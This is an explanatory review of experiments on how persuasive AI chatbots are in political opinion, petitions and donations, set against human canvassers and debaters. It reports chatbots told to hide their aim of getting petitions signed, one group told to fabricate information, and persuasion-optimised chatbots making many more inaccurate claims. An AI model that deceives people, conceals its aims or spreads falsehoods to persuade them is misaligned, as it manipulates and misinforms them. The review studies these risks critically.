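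The reward model added 2.32 points to the Llama models' initial average effect of 7.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint that the effect of the smaller of the two, Llama 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, which put the model level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This gain of about half is probably the source of the abstract's claim that post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%".

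Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and bypass the safeguards that companies put on their largest models. This is partly right, since many small open models run on a laptop. But Llama 8B matched GPT-4o only when a judge chose each of its replies, and that judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's paid service. A propagandist who wanted to avoid the big companies would need an open model good enough to act as judge, and tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions were measured before and after. The data may well be harder to get than the computing power. However, the researchers think their procedure understates what reward models can do, because the judge chose only among drafts that followed the same instructions and would have had more varied options if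 it could also choose between different instructions.

Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. The effect was zero in the second study and 0.80 points in the third, a weighted average gain of 0.63 points on top of 9.8. The researchers suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, so the reward model has less variation to choose from.

### What to tell the chatbot

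Changing a chatbot's instructions is a much cheaper lever than training. In every study the researchers gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. The most basic told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The others were:

- **Information:** present plenty of facts and evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views at length before making any argument.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
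- **Norms:** show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree.
- **Moral reframing:** tie the stance to the person's core moral values.
- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques from debates in the British Parliament.
- **Mega:** read a description of all the strategies and use any or none.

The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving people by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, an improvement of 27%. The next best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive.

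This result bears on an old debate in political psychology. One school holds that people reason to protect their group loyalties, so facts do little to change their minds and appeals to identity or emotion work better. Another holds that new information shifts most people's views somewhat in its direction, whatever they believed at the start. The experiment favours the second school, at least when the persuader is a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the psychological strategies may work less well when an AI uses them. People may find its empathy unconvincing, and a chatbot following the storytelling prompt has no personal experiences to share. The results don't show that human canvassers would persuade more people by presenting statistics than by listening.

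### What to tell the chatbot about the person

Many people expect personalised propaganda to be the most dangerous kind. This fear grew after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to target voters in the 2016 EU referendum and US presidential election. In principle, a chatbot could go much further and write a different argument for every voter.

The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. In the first study they gave the chatbot the participant's starting opinion and written explanation. In the second they trained models on conversations that came with this information plus nine further details, including age, gender, education, party and trust in AI. In the second and third studies they also let the reward model use all of this information when it chose between replies. On average personalisation added 0.43 points to a baseline of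 8.5, and no method added more than one point in any study.

Personalisation helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose one argument for a policy moves older voters by 10 points and younger voters by 8, and another does the reverse. If half of the voters are young, a chatbot that uses the same argument for everyone will average 9 points. One that knows each voter's age will average 10, a gain of one point. If the same argument works best on both groups, knowing their ages adds nothing. The small gains in the experiment therefore suggest that people are more alike in what persuades them than those who fear targeting assume.

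The experiment may have made personalisation look weaker than it could be, for two reasons. Every chatbot could read what the participant typed, so even the versions without personal data learned something about that person. The personal data were also the kind a survey collects, which is less detailed than what a companion app might gather over months of private conversation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about personalisation with richer data.

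### All the levers at once

The researchers next estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if its maker optimised every factor for persuasion. They trained a statistical model to predict how far opinions would move under each combination of chatbot, training, prompt and personalisation, and used it to select the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, rather than building a new chatbot. They based each prediction on data that excluded that conversation. The combinations that look best in any large experiment owe some of their success to luck, so selecting and measuring them on the same data overstates their effect.

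In these 500 conversations the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average conversation. Among people who had disagreed with the stance at the start, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. Opponents' figures are larger because they have further to move, but they are also the people campaigners most want to reach. An average shift of 26 points on a 100-point scale is very large for political persuasion. However, this was an immediate effect among paid participants who had agreed to a conversation, and the 500 conversations were about half of one per cent of the total.

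### Why facts seem to work

Hackenburg and colleagues think that most of the factors that make a chatbot more persuasive work through information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot makes in a conversation. "Nurses' pay has fallen by a tenth since 2010" counts as a fact-checkable claim, whether or not it's true, but "The government should pay nurses more" does not. Chatbots made an average of 22.5 such claims in the 500 most persuasive conversations, compared with 5.6 across all conversations.

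To get the numbers, the researchers had GPT-4o go through 668,823 chatbot messages and extract every checkable claim, which gave 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, which is close. (The Oxford press release credits professional fact-checkers with evaluating nearly half a million claims. AI did almost all of it.)

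In several parts of the experiment, chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive. The information prompt produced the most claims and the largest persuasive effect. It had an especially strong effect on the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model, which made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. With the reward model, the Llama models made more claims and were more persuasive. The researchers estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned showed the same pattern.

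When the researchers compared the eight prompts, each additional claim went with a gain of 0.30 points. We can use that figure to check how much of the extra persuasion in the 500 best conversations the extra claims might explain:

- The chatbots made 22.5 − 5.6 = 16.9 more claims than average.
- At 0.30 points each, these would add 16.9 × 0.30 = 5.1 points.
- The observed gap in persuasion was 15.9 − 9.4 = 6.5 points.

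The extra claims would account for nearly four-fifths of the gap. The 95% range for the gain per claim is 0.23 to 0.38 points, which gives a predicted total gain of 3.9 to 6.4 points.

This good match doesn't prove that facts caused the change in opinion. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the experiment does show that the information prompt is more persuasive than the others, but they did not randomise how many claims each chatbot made. A chatbot told to present evidence may also write longer replies, sound more confident or organise its argument better, and any of these could explain the persuasion instead. The estimated correlation of 0.77 is also imprecise because it is based on only eight prompts. Its 95% range runs from 0.09, almost no relationship, to 0.99, an almost perfect one.

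The same calculation also fails badly for the reward model. It led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each should have added about 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.32 points, nearly seven times as much. Evidently the reward model was selecting replies for some quality that a count of claims doesn't capture, perhaps the relevance of the claims or how well the replies dealt with what the participant had just said. Isolating the effect of information would require varying only the number of facts in the replies while keeping their length and tone constant.

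A chatbot can produce a relevant statistic on any subject within seconds, which no human debater can do. If the mechanism is real, this gives chatbots an advantage, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that AI could out-persuade even elite humans.

### The cost in accuracy

Most of what the chatbots claimed was true. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate. Two human fact-checkers checked 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.84. Those messages all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so nobody tested the AI's ratings against human judgement on the later models that made the most false claims.

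The techniques that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third. GPT-4.5's scores differed enough between these studies, a few weeks apart, to suggest that the exact percentages aren't very dependable, but accuracy fell in both. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.22 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

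Greater persuasiveness did not always reduce accuracy. Among models trained the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 points without changing persuasiveness. The trade-off therefore comes from particular techniques, especially the information prompt and the unknown changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o, so developers might be able to avoid it.

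Persuasive chatbots may make more false claims because falsehoods persuade better than facts, since a chatbot that invents its evidence can always come up with something convincing. The falsehoods may instead be a by-product of making more claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's own summary of the study, raises the idea that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims runs out of reliable facts and moves on to weaker ones. The numbers fit this explanation quite well. Ordinary conversations averaged about one inaccurate claim out of 5.6, and the 500 most persuasive averaged nearly seven out of 22.5. About six of the 17 extra claims were therefore false, an error rate of roughly 35%, or twice the rate for the first 5.6 claims.

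Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccurate claims make chatbots more persuasive. In the second study, they told one group of chatbots, all running on Llama 405B, to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher for these chatbots than for those given the ordinary information prompt, but they were no more persuasive. Their persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all conditions in the three studies, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

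The second piece of evidence, the comparison across conditions, is stronger because it draws on much larger differences in accuracy. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about one more in every 40 claims, which would scarcely have affected people's opinions even if lies were much more persuasive than facts. The comparison across conditions still has the same weakness as the rest of the evidence on information density, because only the conditions were randomly assigned, not the claims. On balance, the by-product explanation looks more likely.

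If false claims don't help a chatbot persuade people, an honest campaign can check its chatbot's facts without making it less persuasive. But a campaign that never intended to lie could still spread many falsehoods by asking its chatbot for as much evidence as possible.

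## Can AI persuade better than expert humans, and does it change what people do?

The 77,000-person study compared chatbots with one another and with written messages from a language model. It included no human campaigners, so the researchers could only predict that AI would out-persuade the best people. It also measured opinions, not actions, although campaigns usually want votes, signatures or money. In 2026, members of the same team released two preprints (papers not yet formally peer-reviewed) that address these gaps.

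Earlier studies had mostly compared chatbots with ordinary people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had participants debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 in short rounds. Some opponents received personal details about the participant. When the human and the AI were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

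In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for people who could persuade better than newer models. They revised the paper in November under a narrower title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The figures below come from the June version unless otherwise noted.

### The human competitors

In the first three of the paper's four experiments, the researchers measured opinions before and after a typed conversation, as they had in the 77,000-person study. The ten British policies included keeping the monarchy, letting in more immigrants and raising the state pension age. Software randomly paired participants with a human or an AI model as they arrived, without telling them which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. Across all four experiments,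 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In these three experiments, the researchers gave them the information prompt, which was the most persuasive prompt in the levers study.

The weakest human group was 132 ordinary Prolific workers paid £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. Researchers who study forecasting have found that a few "superforecasters" consistently beat everyone else, and the team wanted to know whether some people are similarly exceptional at persuasion. Before the first experiment, they ran a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks. 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with 2,634 other people, and the most persuasive advanced after each round. The team invited roughly the top tenth to compete against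 the AI, and 87 did.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted for the policies they expected to argue best, and every other group had to argue the same ones. Each debater spent about eight hours researching the issues, and the team paid them £30 an hour for it. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the team paid them £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in the job.

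Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed within their own groups for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their success relative to the AI and averaged a little over £8.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
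| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads compare each group with AI's average over three experiments, about 12.9 points. The last compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment, where AI did slightly better than its average. Skill and preparation clearly helped the humans, since the coached debaters moved opinion about twice as far as the ordinary workers. But AI was nearly three times as persuasive as the ordinary workers, who are probably closest to the volunteers who staff most campaigns.

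The canvassers did no better than the best amateurs, which may reflect the medium more than their ability. Doorstep fundraisers rely on voice, expression and knowing when to stop talking, and these skills help little in a text chat.

About 5% of participants dropped out after being paired with a partner, and in the first two experiments people with a human partner dropped out more often. This could distort the comparison if the people who stayed with a human were unusually patient or agreeable, or the reverse. AI still outperformed humans after the researchers applied Lee bounds, a standard correction that discards the most favourable results from the group that lost fewer people.

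### Did any individual beat the AI?

Because an average can hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments. The 318 estimates include two for each of the 43 debaters who competed both before and after coaching. None exceeded the AI's average, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the first experiment gave each debater only about 18 conversations, too few for a precise estimate. The researchers' method therefore pulled each person's result towards their group's average, which would also have lowered the estimate for an exceptionally persuasive person. When they repeated the analysis without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been as good as the AI, chance would have produced about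 16. A rare person who can beat these models in a chat window may exist, but there is no sign of one in these results.

AI also led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger with people who initially opposed the policy (8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of opening opinions) than with those who initially supported it (3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up).

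Formal debates between AI and human experts have been much closer. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts in Oxford-style debates, and a panel of five raters judged each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth among 21 debaters. The raters scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but no higher for convincingness or evidence. This result may well be compatible with the earlier one, because the audience in a formal debate hears both sides, normally for similar lengths of time, so a model can't win by saying more than its opponent.

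### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both ends. They gave the returning debaters a coaching tool based on the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could argue with the AI, read its instructions and reread their own conversations, with notes on how much each one had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old conversation. Each debater spent two four-hour sessions with the tool.

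The debaters seem to have learned what the AI was doing. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% range −0.5 to +2.5), which could be due to chance.

In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. For some conversations in the second experiment, the researchers therefore used a "constrained" AI, which waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 51 words.

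Delaying a reply is easy, but models often fail to follow a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day to make up for earlier errors. If *E* is the intended average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations completed, the new limit is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). For example, a model that should average 50 words but has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations gets a limit of (50 − 30) / 0.5, or 40 words, for the second half.

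The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a range of about 1.7 either way. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points, about the same as its lead over the coached debaters.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) fairly describes this experiment as one in which the researchers kept adding help for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two matched. Even without its speed advantage, the model was as good as champion debaters who had six weeks to prepare, and a real campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down.

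### Was it the facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive because it can give far more information in a conversation. Over seven replies, the AI would write about 2,000 words and a debater fewer than 400. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. The debaters made about three before coaching and 54% more after it, which would be four or five.

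The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. After controlling for it, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and AI. Participants' ratings were consistent with this. People who talked to the constrained AI rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower than people who talked to the unconstrained one, but they rated how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it only 6 or 7 points lower.

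This is better evidence than the levers study provides, because the researchers randomly assigned the limits on length and speed. But the limits changed more than the number of facts. A 51-word reply also leaves less room to respond to what the other person just said, and a 92-second wait may bore people. So the experiment shows that length and speed matter, but the number of facts is only the most likely reason.

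The comparison between the constrained AI and the coached debaters also fits the theory badly. Their messages were similar in length and moved opinion equally far, although the constrained AI made more than twice as many claims. If only the number of claims mattered, the constrained AI should have been more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose or explained their facts better. When the researchers included the constrained AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, though the range (from −0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

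Tom Stafford, a professor of psychology at the University of Sheffield, called fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness, not bad" in a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). If people change their minds because they have learned something, AI is not bypassing their judgement.

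This holds only if the facts are true and people can weigh them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate. A participant who gets 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, and hardly anyone could check them that fast. Someone who reasonably trusts many plausible statistics will be misinformed if the model made them up.

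### Asking people to do something

Five of the eight researchers behind the June paper had already released two experiments in April on whether AI can get people to act. In total, 14,779 British adults took part, some of them twice.

Most participants talked to an AI model about a real petition from an organisation such as the Woodland Trust, Refugee Action or Compassion in World Farming. The researchers told the model to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group, about a fifth of participants, talked to the model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards a form popped up where participants could sign by entering a name and email address, which went to the petition's website.

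In the first experiment, in September 2025, 8,000 people talked to one of five models. Besides the petition, they could:

- donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4;
- click a button repeatedly to raise 3p a click for the organisation, up to £3;
- redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, a body that evaluates charities.

The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points.

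The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight strategies for getting people to act, with 9,950 participants. In one, the model tried to stir sympathy and outrage. In others, it got participants to plan when and where to sign, told them they were the kind of person who acts on their values, led them through a series of small commitments, or asked how they would feel later if they had done nothing. Two strategies relied on facts about the issue and on evidence of what a single person's action achieves, respectively. The last prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose among them.

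Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points overall, or roughly one extra signature for every five conversations. The eight strategies added between 16.2 and 23.7 points. All of them did better than the approach that had worked best for changing attitudes, but the researchers regarded the differences among them as small. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could spread eight equally good strategies over 4 or 5 points, so most of the 7.5-point range may be noise.

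The researchers also measured support for each petition before and after the conversation. As in earlier work, conversations that gave people more information did more to change their attitudes, but there was no sign that they did more to make people act. The researchers also found no correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. A weak link could still exist, because correlations across a small number of conditions are imprecise, but the chatbot that changes opinions most may not collect the most signatures.

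### Why changing minds and prompting action can come apart

The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In the levers study, by contrast, opponents' attitudes changed the most, which helps to explain the missing correlation.

Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot about a petition for free school meals (the figures are invented). Fifty oppose the idea and rate it 30 out of 100, and fifty support it and rate it 75. One chatbot argues from evidence. The opponents rise to 45 and the supporters to 78, so the average rating goes up by 9 points. But nobody signs, because the opponents still don't support the idea and the supporters, who already agreed, still haven't got round to it. A second chatbot changes nobody's rating but persuades 20 of the supporters to sign immediately, which raises the share of people who sign by 20 percentage points.

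An opinion study would rank the first chatbot as the more dangerous persuader, even though the second would get more people to sign a petition. This matters for what the institute should measure. Changing the outcome of a referendum may require winning over opponents, but getting supporters to turn out, donate or protest can also change an election, and a test of attitudes would miss that. The researchers similarly warn in their April preprint that results based on attitudes risk seriously misrepresenting AI's effect on behaviour.

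### AI against professional fundraisers

The April results also shaped the last experiment in the June paper, in which AI and canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm, AppcoUK, had provided a team that raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen canvassers took part, again paid £140 an hour, with prizes for the best.

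The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to give concrete evidence of what an individual donation achieves, one of the strategies from April. After a conversation that lasted a median of ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity, so one percentage point of the bonus is one penny per person.

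In the June version, canvassers raised 6.4 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised 17.2 pence more, which is the source of the claim that AI was "nearly 3x" as effective. In the November version, the figures are 6.6 and 21.3 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. Almost all of the change between versions is in the AI's result.

Neither multiple is very reliable, because the 95% range for the canvassers' effect in June ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. If their true effect were 12 pence, the AI's 17.2 would be less than one and a half times as much, and if it were 2 pence, more than eight times. The difference in pence is much more reliable. In June it was 10.8, with a range of 6.4 to 15.1, so the AI almost certainly raised more. It persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

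The canvassers may have done worse because they were bad at typing, but they knew the cause well and had a financial reason to try. Participants also gave up money they would otherwise have kept, so the effect was probably not limited to what they said.

### Does the donation experiment show that information makes people act?

The June paper attributes AI's advantage over humans to information. The April experiments found that information changes attitudes but found no sign that it drives behaviour. In the donation experiment, the AI was told to provide facts and raised more money than the canvassers, which might suggest that information does drive behaviour.

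The experiment doesn't settle whether the facts made the difference, because it tested only one version of the AI. The researchers would have needed to compare it with an AI that used another approach, such as outrage or small commitments, and in April such approaches had done about as well. The experiment also had no constrained AI, so it can't show whether AI raises more money because it writes more. Unlike facts about child poverty, these facts were evidence that a pound will do some good, which addresses doubts about whether acting would make any difference.

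The researchers asked participants to rate their partner on seven possible reasons for giving, with two questions for each. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions, including those about six strategies it had not been told to use. Its largest lead was on getting people to plan when and how they would act, not on evidence of impact. The AI may have used many techniques regardless of its instructions. But people who liked their partner, or who had just given it some money, may well have rated it higher on everything, and we can't tell which technique worked from ratings that all move together.

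The two preprints are nevertheless compatible. The June paper uses information to explain why AI changes opinions more than human experts do, which is a good but incomplete explanation. The April experiments compare AI strategies with one another and show that the choice of strategy has little effect on actions. Neither explains why AI is better than a professional at getting people to act. An experiment that asked for donations through a fast AI and a slow one, with and without facts, would help greatly to explain this.

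### Typed conversations, paid participants and small requests

All of these conversations were typed. The November paper's title reflects this limit, and Hackenburg and colleagues write that humans might do better, or worse, by voice or face to face. They also cite some reason to doubt that humans would do much better. In earlier studies, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding shows how a good doorstep fundraiser would compare with a chatbot.

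Participants in the expert comparison didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, and many people might resist being persuaded by an AI if they knew. The researchers report that labelling written messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. That is some evidence against such resistance, but long conversations with a known chatbot may be different.

Participants were also paid about £12 an hour. Someone in a paid study will sit through a 14-minute argument about the monarchy that they would abandon at home. They may also guess what the researchers want and act accordingly. The control group partly addresses this, because its members saw the same donation screen and petition form. But only the other participants had just spent ten minutes with a partner urging them to give, and some may have treated the request as part of the paid task.

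The requests were also small. Signing a petition takes a name and an email address, and nobody could give Save the Children more than the £1 bonus. Linch argues that the June paper considerably overstates its donation result because canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. The average donor to AppcoUK's real campaign gave about £36 of their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that results might differ for larger or recurring donations, or for the choice of a candidate. Some of the petitions were easy to agree with, such as one to protect trees. If the effects come mainly from people who already agree, causes with fewer supporters would probably gain fewer signatures.

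The November version of the June paper includes a follow-up in September 2026, at least four months after the experiments ended. By then most of the effect on attitudes had faded, and the researchers could detect no effect on donations. This weakens the case that one conversation has much long-term effect on opinions. Fading matters less for actions, because a petition keeps its signatures even if the signers lose interest. A campaign that needs someone to act only once still has to reach them at the right moment, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers getting people's attention much harder than persuading them.

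## Would these effects appear outside a paid experiment?

Researchers paid everyone who took part in the persuasion trials. A campaign has to find people who will discuss politics with a chatbot in their own time, while its rivals argue the opposite. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. A paid experiment ensures that participants receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it.

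In its summary of the 77,000-person study, AISI wrote that it "remains unclear" to what extent people would hold such conversations voluntarily, and that there was little evidence of anyone using chatbots for malicious persuasion at scale. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) wrote in their April preprint on petitions, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, that paying participants had given them "a degree of captive attention". Because their eight strategies had produced fairly similar results, they suspected that the main bottleneck was getting people to engage at all.

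Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, makes the sceptics' case in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, an opinion piece for Transformer. He argues that deeply held political views are hard to shift, that people distrust political messages in general, and that persuaders must compete for scarce attention. He also expects voters to discount chatbots they see as hostile, as they already discount politicians and newspapers they dislike. He and Sacha Altay make the argument at greater length in *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and note that the worst predictions about AI in recent national elections did not come true. This is good evidence against very large effects, but a shift of half a percentage point would be impossible to detect in an election result.

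### Trials during real campaigns

Trials run around elections cast serious doubt on the claim about deeply held views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

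More than 2,000 people took part in the American trial. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Among those who had not intended to vote for the chatbot's candidate, one in 35 changed their planned vote to Trump and one in 21 to Harris, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*. In Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten switched. About a third of the American shift in opinion remained weeks later, PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports.

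These participants were living through real campaigns, surrounded by adverts and news coverage, so the trials partly address the objection about rival messages. Competition may explain the smaller American effect, since voters there had been hearing about Donald Trump for years and a chatbot could probably tell them little that was new. But the participants were still volunteers in a study who knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) cautions for this reason that the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

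Newer models have also done better than ordinary campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for charging undocumented immigrants the lower college fees that states offer their own residents. The increase was 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points and an advert by 5.9. A technical fault had left the advert blank, so the researchers took the 5.9 figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

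Their results also complicate the institute's finding about facts. They reused the institute's information prompt and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, the prompt increased the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0.

A rival campaign can also attack the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28% (95% range 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the misconception fell from 34% to 22%, and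 those who read the warning wrote more and argued more. Simon was right to expect some discounting, but nearly three-quarters of the effect survived. However, a single warning just before the chat is a milder test than months of attacks from a party people trust.

### The price of a persuaded voter

In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both of Zaller's steps. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots running Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first, both raised support for lower college fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The chatbot told some participants it was a human and others it was an AI, and this made no detectable difference. This is useful because participants in the institute's comparison with human experts didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

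The researchers then bought real advertisements inviting people to chat. They divided the cost of each conversation by the 5-point lasting effect to estimate the cost of one lasting supporter. At $3.68 a conversation, for example, one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
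| Advert on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The adverts look more expensive than the chatbots only because Chen and colleagues assumed that adverts would keep 1% of their experimental effect on YouTube, but did not discount the chatbots' effect. This cut the adverts' effect from 5 points to 0.05. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the Meta conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, each persuaded voter would cost more than $500 without the $1 reward and about $380 with it.

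Someone who answers an advert and types replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so chatbots may need a smaller discount than adverts. But they do need one, because the researchers compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The assumptions therefore favour the chatbots. This strengthens the paper's reassuring conclusion that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but it also makes "chatbots are cheaper" a poor summary. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reported the journal version's range of $48 to $75 without mentioning the discount.

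Finding enough people to talk to the chatbot is harder than paying them. The advert with the $1 reward reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Another 29 stopped after one. If the same share of 130 million American adults responded, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. A campaign on Prolific, which has around 110,000 active users in the United States, could gain at most 5,500. Better models make each conversation more persuasive without making people more likely to start one.

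### How often people talk politics with chatbots

People also bring political questions to chatbots without an advert prompting them, though not often. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, but only a small proportion knowingly ask one about politics or elections, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Voters also meet the output of language models without seeking it, because social media platforms now use the models to check facts and moderate posts, and journalists and campaigns use them for research and writing.

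Surveys depend on what people remember and admit. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, instead studied 4.3 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025 in three public collections. He used a language model to label them and checked a sample by hand. Political content, defined broadly enough to include help with government forms, appeared in 3.9% of conversations. In the largest collection the figure was 3.3%, and only 4.8% of those political conversations were about elections and voting, or roughly one in 600 of all conversations in that collection.

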